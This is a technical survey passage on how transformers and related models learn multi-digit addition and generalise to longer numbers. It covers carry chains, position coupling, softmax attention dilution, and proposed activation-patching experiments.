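*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) carried out part of this test by varying the chain length while keeping the numbers and answers the same length. It studied masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. A model trained with a method called PUMA did badly on long carry chains when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, but recovered when it had to start with the units. Its weights were the same both times, so the difference came from the order in which it filled in the digits. Models trained with another method, PAPL, still made substantial errors.

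Matched sums are easy to construct when the totals are close to a power of ten, as with 381 + 618 and 381 + 619. *Shattered Compositionality* includes a test set of sums near such boundaries. The models remained generally accurate on it, though less so with more addends. These sums had only three digits, so they did not test longer chains.

When numbers are very short, researchers can test every possible sum instead of a sample. *NCPU* did this with its grid-based adders, and two eight-bit models failed on 7 and 6 of the 65,536 possible pairs. A random test of 1,000 sums would have about a 90% chance of missing all seven of the first model's failures. Testing every pair is still practical for three-digit decimal numbers, which have a million pairs, but not for much longer ones.

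*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports the accuracy of models that write out their steps, for each combination of number length and longest carry chain. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but at a given number length it did not fall steadily as the chains got longer. The sums with long and short chains evidently differed in other ways too, so a fair comparison has to keep the rest of each sum as similar as possible.

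## Whether the model still finds the right digits in longer numbers

On longer numbers, models sometimes add digits from different columns, a mistake that has nothing to do with carrying. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 10 digits and found that the models' mistakes on 11-digit sums often came from adding the digits next to the right ones.

### Digits from the wrong column

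The distance between matching digits may explain this. It is 11 tokens in a sum of two 10-digit numbers and 12 in a sum of two 11-digit numbers, so a model that still attended 11 tokens away would find the digit next to the matching one.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by writing the two digits of each column side by side. This did not help with longer numbers, and the mistakes moved to the neighbouring position in the answer. Besides matching digits, the model evidently has to keep track of which column comes next, and it can get this wrong even when each pair of digits is already together.

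Index hints help with both tasks. Without them, none of the models trained on sums of up to 40 digits could add longer numbers, whichever position encoding they used, even in the best of ten runs. Models with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which they had trained on, though the same designs had done reasonably well when trained and tested on 10 digits. So finding the right digits becomes harder in long numbers even when a model has trained on them.

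With hints, models using encodings other than FIRE instead got the start or end of the sum wrong, and often stopped too early. Such answers count as wrong even if every carry is right.

### One label for each column

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, made the lookup much easier by changing how the model numbers its input. Normally, each token has its own position number. With position coupling, all the digits of one column share a number, including the answer digit. For 381 + 619, with the answer in reversed order, the labels could be:

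| Token | 3 | 8 | 1 | + | 6 | 1 | 9 | = | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

All three units digits have the label 8, and all three tens digits have the label 7. In training, the labels start from a random number each time, so training covers the whole range of labels even though the sums are short. Researchers have to fix the size of that range in advance, which limits the length of the numbers the model can add. In most of the experiments, the limit was 200 digits.

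McLeish and colleagues independently developed a very similar method, called Abacus embeddings, with a different input format. Both methods resemble index hints, but they put a shared position number in each digit's representation, whereas a hint is a separate token. Hints therefore double the length of the input, and the model has to learn which digit each hint belongs to and write the hints in its answer.

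The change greatly extended the range of lengths that models could handle:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums handled with FIRE and index hints | Longest sums handled with position coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits (the limit) |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits (the limit) |

The two columns come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. Zhou, Alon and colleagues reported their best runs. Cho and colleagues used a stricter standard, requiring the median run to get more than 95% of sums right, but they also used 200-digit sums to choose the best version of each model. They also tested index hints in models trained on up to 30 digits, which could not add numbers of more than 50 digits and failed completely from 70 digits.

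This is strong evidence that lookup limited the earlier models. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits had evidently learned to carry well enough for random 70-digit sums when labels showed which digits belonged together. But the researchers supplied those labels, so the result does not show that a model can learn to line up long numbers by itself.

It also does not rule out a short lookahead. By the earlier calculation, a model that used only three lower columns to compute each digit would get about 97% of random 70-digit sums right and about 91% of 200-digit sums.

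### A one-layer adder

Cho and colleagues prove, by giving weights that work, that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can add numbers exactly if it has these labels and writes its answer in reversed order.

Suppose the model has just written the tens digit of 381 + 619, which is 0 and has the label 7. The first head attends to the digits whose label is one lower, which are the 3 and the 6 in the hundreds column. These add up to 9. The second head attends to the digits with the same label, 7, which are the 8 and the 1 in the tens column and the new 0.

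The second head's digits determine the carry. Call the two digits of the question a and b, and the answer digit c. In any column,

a + b + carry in = 10 × carry out + c

so

a + b − c = 10 × carry out − carry in

The right-hand side can only be −1, 0, 9 or 10, and it is 9 or 10 exactly when the column produces a carry. Here it is 8 + 1 − 0 = 9, so a carry enters the hundreds. The neurons add the carry to the 9 from the first head, and the model writes 0. For 381 + 618, the tens digit of the answer is 9, so the right-hand side is 8 + 1 − 9 = 0 and there is no carry.

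This rule always agrees with the reversed-order RASP-L program when the written digits are right, but the two can differ after a mistake. For example, if a column has a pair sum of 13 and the model wrongly writes 9, the RASP-L program still carries, but the one-layer adder calculates 13 − 9 = 4, and its neurons signal no carry. Changing a written digit could therefore also show which of the two rules a trained model resembles.

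Nothing in the adder's carry rule depends on the length of the number or of the carry chain. Its limits come from the lookup. Each label needs its own code, a list of +1s and −1s, and longer codes allow more labels. If the model represents each token with d numbers, it can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits

where the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 37, the limit is 1,022 digits. With d = 512, the size Cho and colleagues used in many of their trained models, it would be about 10⁷⁴ digits.

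The heads must also separate the right tokens from the wrong ones more sharply as the input grows. In the proof, it is enough for the right tokens to score higher by 6 plus the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, which is about 12 for 100-digit numbers and 21 for million-digit numbers. This gap grows very slowly, but any fixed set of weights can produce only a limited gap, so even this adder is exact only up to some length.

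A one-layer transformer needs position information to add numbers. Without it, the model has to begin its answers to 12 + 34 and 13 + 24 with the same digit, because the two questions contain the same tokens and end with the same token. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a model could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums entirely right.

### What the trained heads attend to

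A trained transformer may not learn the weights in the proof, so Cho and colleagues trained a model of the same size on sums of up to five digits and examined its attention on 10,000 six-digit sums. The attention of its two heads closely matched the proof. One head attended to the two digits of the next column, and the other to all three digits of the column just answered.

The second pattern is important because it includes the digit the model has just written, which a reversed-order model could leave unused. This model has only one layer, so it can compute each digit only from what its two heads retrieve directly. If they retrieve digits from just two columns, the model has to use its last written digit to follow a carry through a chain of 9s.

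This is one of the few observations of a working adder's attention on numbers longer than those it was trained on, though only by one digit. The attention maps are averages and leave out weights below 1%, so they could hide unusual behaviour on long carry chains. Cho and colleagues also did not switch off either head or patch its output, so their claim that one head handles the sum and the other the carry is based on where the heads attend, as it was for Quirke and Barez's one-layer model.

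A similar model with two heads, trained on up to 160 digits, could add 500-digit numbers. A model that used just the next three lower columns to determine each carry would get only about 80% of random sums of that length right. This makes a very short lookahead unlikely, though a test with long carry chains would be more convincing.

Digit order still mattered with position coupling. One-layer models were nearly perfect when they wrote the answer in reverse and both numbers had leading zeros to make them equally long. When all the digits were in forward order, the models did slightly worse even at the trained lengths. This would fit with the labels helping the model find the right digits while it still has to predict carries before writing the lower digits. Larger models did better in forward order than small ones.

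### More than two numbers

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) extended the method to sums of many numbers in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. They gave each digit two labels, one for its column and one for the number it belongs to, because a model adding thirty numbers has to find the right number as well as the right column.

The model also writes a running total after each number. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. At each step, it adds only the latest total and the next number. The second label connects that total to the number, and the first lines up their columns.

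The researchers trained models on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. The median model got at least 90% of sums right with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits each. For the largest sums, it had to write nearly 1,000 digits, and a mistake in one running total would normally make the next one wrong too. Models that used FIRE or no position encoding also wrote running totals but failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits each.

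A similar difference appeared on the even-or-odd task, which has no carries. When models wrote down the answer so far after each bit, those with FIRE or no position encoding did well up to 35 bits, while those with position coupling were nearly perfect up to 100. All the models could use the same simple rule at each step, so the difference probably comes from how well they found the next bit.

### Attention spread over more tokens

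An attention head can also have the right lookup rule and still retrieve the right digit mixed with information from other tokens. Attention turns scores into weights with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Every token therefore gets some weight, and each extra token takes a little from the others.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that this limits how sharply a head can focus. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token out of n can receive more than e^δ/n of the attention. They also show that this difference has a fixed upper limit in any trained transformer of the usual kind whose inputs come from a finite set. The weight on any single token must therefore approach zero as the number of tokens grows.

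Suppose a head gives the two correct digits a score exactly 6 higher than every other token. Their share of the attention is then

2e⁶ ÷ (2e⁶ + number of other tokens)

Suppose also that the head doubles the average it retrieves, to turn two digits into a pair sum, and that every other token holds 4.5, the average digit. With the input format of the one-layer adder, near the end of the answer, a column containing 9 + 9 would look like this:

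| Digits in each number | Tokens | Attention on the right digits | Pair sum of 18 reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 96% | 17.7 |
| 40 | 124 | 87% | 16.8 |
| 100 | 304 | 73% | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 3,004 | 21% | 10.9 |

If later layers had learned to read these values on sums of up to 40 digits, they would read an 18 in a 100-digit sum as a 16 or 17. The model would then write the wrong digit, even though its attention head had given the highest scores to the right column.

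Limited numerical precision makes this worse. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. In the example, pair sums of 9 and 10 would read as 9 and 9.21 at 1,000 digits, which bfloat16 would still store as different values. At 10,000 digits, they would read as 9 and 9.03, and bfloat16 would store both as 9.

But attention weakens too slowly to explain every failure. Going from 10 to 11 digits reduces the attention share in the example only from 96.2% to 95.8%, which can hardly explain why models trained on 10 digits failed at 11. A much better explanation for that failure is that the models attended to the wrong column. Weakening attention is more plausible as a cause of occasional errors at several times the training length.

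How much it matters in practice depends on the gap that heads learn between their highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues trained a model with one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on that item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set's size. They also measured the gap in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, close to the 6 in the example.

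Some heads had much larger gaps, up to 14.8 in the smaller model. A head that scored one token 14.8 higher than all the others would still give that token half its attention in a context of 2.6 million tokens. The measurements don't show which kind of head retrieves digits in addition, so they can't show whether attention would weaken enough to affect a 100-digit sum.

One experiment that could help is to multiply all of a head's scores by a constant greater than 1, which makes its attention sharper. This should improve accuracy on long sums if the right digits have the highest scores but too little weight, and make the errors worse if a neighbouring digit has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues give a similar reason for not making a trained transformer's attention as sharp as possible.

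### Models that keep the carry as a state

Some models avoid these problems by storing the carry in a state that they update at every step. *Rational Transductors*, by Mohri (2026), adds such a state to a transformer. Each input token selects a matrix that multiplies the state. For addition, the state only has to store the carry and keep it unchanged when a pair of digits sums to 9.

The model got every sum right up to 1,000 digits. Its training sums had up to 40 digits according to the paper's text, or 20 according to a figure caption. The model appears to receive both digits of a column together, since each step needs their sum. If so, it has almost no need to find the right digits, and its success shows only that it can learn to carry.

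Even that may not extend to very long chains. The model can bring the probabilities in the matrices close to 0 or 1 but not exactly to either, so it may lose a little of the carry at every 9. If it lost 0.1% each time and none returned, 99% of the carry would remain after ten 9s but only 37% after 1,000. Tests on random sums would not reveal this, because such long chains almost never occur in them.

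An ordinary transformer in the same experiment got no 100-digit sums right. Mohri attributes this to the difficulty of maintaining a carry over hundreds of steps, but the comparison does not establish that. The transformer used a separate learned vector for each position. In a counting experiment in the same paper, the vectors for positions beyond the training length still had their random initial values. If that was also true for addition, the model received meaningless position information on long sums and would probably have failed even on sums with no carries. Position coupling avoids this problem by starting the labels at random places.

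Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, replace attention with movement around a grid, much as a person does a sum on squared paper. At each step, the model reads one cell, updates its internal state, writes a symbol and moves at most one cell. Longer numbers require more steps, but they can't dilute what the model reads.

The training data were complete records of another program working through 225 decimal sums, with numbers of at most three digits. The best model then made no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, the length at which the graphics card ran out of memory. A sum of that length took about 12 million steps, or nearly 5,000 per column. That is roughly twice the number of digits in each number, as one would expect if the model moved back and forth between the two numbers for each column.

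The records included every symbol the program wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state. This gave the model far more guidance than a transformer trained only on questions and answers would get, so its success is weak evidence of what such a transformer would learn.

The test sums also had easier carries than their lengths suggest. At each length, Papazov and colleagues tested a few random sums and all 100 pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit, which they had found to be the hardest cases. In a sum such as 444 + 555, every column adds up to 9 but no carry starts, while in 777 + 555 every column creates its own carry. None of these 100 sums makes a carry travel through a column that adds up to 9, and the random sums would rarely have made one travel through more than three or four such columns.

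Papazov and colleagues relied on tests rather than a proof. They note that no general method can verify that a model of this kind follows the correct procedure on every input, because that would mean deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. This doesn't rule out a proof for one small model.

### Patching a carry at untrained lengths

To find out whether a transformer uses the same carry rule on longer numbers, researchers would have to patch the carry in a model that still adds those numbers correctly. The circuit studies by Quirke, Kruthoff, Wang and their colleagues do not include this experiment. Kruthoff examined a model's internals on numbers twice as long as those it was trained on, but the model got only a fifth of those sums right. Cho and colleagues' attention maps come from a model that can add longer numbers, but they involve no patching.

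A model with position coupling, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, would be a good subject. Researchers could first locate the carry signal in 20-digit sums by comparing examples whose digit pairs have matching sums, and record how the model's internal state differs between "carry" and "no carry". They would then add that difference, unchanged, at the same layer in 150-digit sums.

A useful test would be to add a number made of 150 fives to one made of 150 fours. Every column adds up to 9, so the answer is 150 nines. The researchers would insert a single carry as the model writes the tens digit, which should change from 9 to 0. If the model works out each carry from the last digit it wrote, it should continue the chain on its own, writing 148 more zeros and a leading 1. If it works out carries from a few lower columns of the input numbers, it should write a single 0 and return to 9s,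 because those columns have not changed.

A second step would separate carrying from lookup. In long sums that the model gets wrong, researchers could direct its heads to the right columns, much as Wang and colleagues strengthened attention to chosen digits, but without indicating where the carries are. The different views predict different results:

| What the model has learned | Effect of the inserted carry at 150 digits | Effect of correcting the lookup |
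|---|---|---|
| A length-independent rule with an unreliable lookup | The same as at 20 digits, and the chain continues | Most errors disappear |
| A carry rule that works only near the trained lengths | Weaker than at 20 digits, or different | Many errors remain |
| A short lookahead | One digit changes, then the 9s return | Errors above long runs of 9s remain |

If the effect were weak at 150 digits, researchers would need to repeat the first step on 150-digit sums and look for a new signal, because the model might represent the same carry differently in longer numbers. If they found one that worked, the model would still be computing a carry at that length.

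The experiment should also include training runs that fail on long sums, since runs with the same accuracy at the trained lengths can differ widely on longer ones. If correcting the digit lookup fixed most of a failed run's errors, including those on long carry chains, the model had learned to carry but not to find the right digits in longer numbers.
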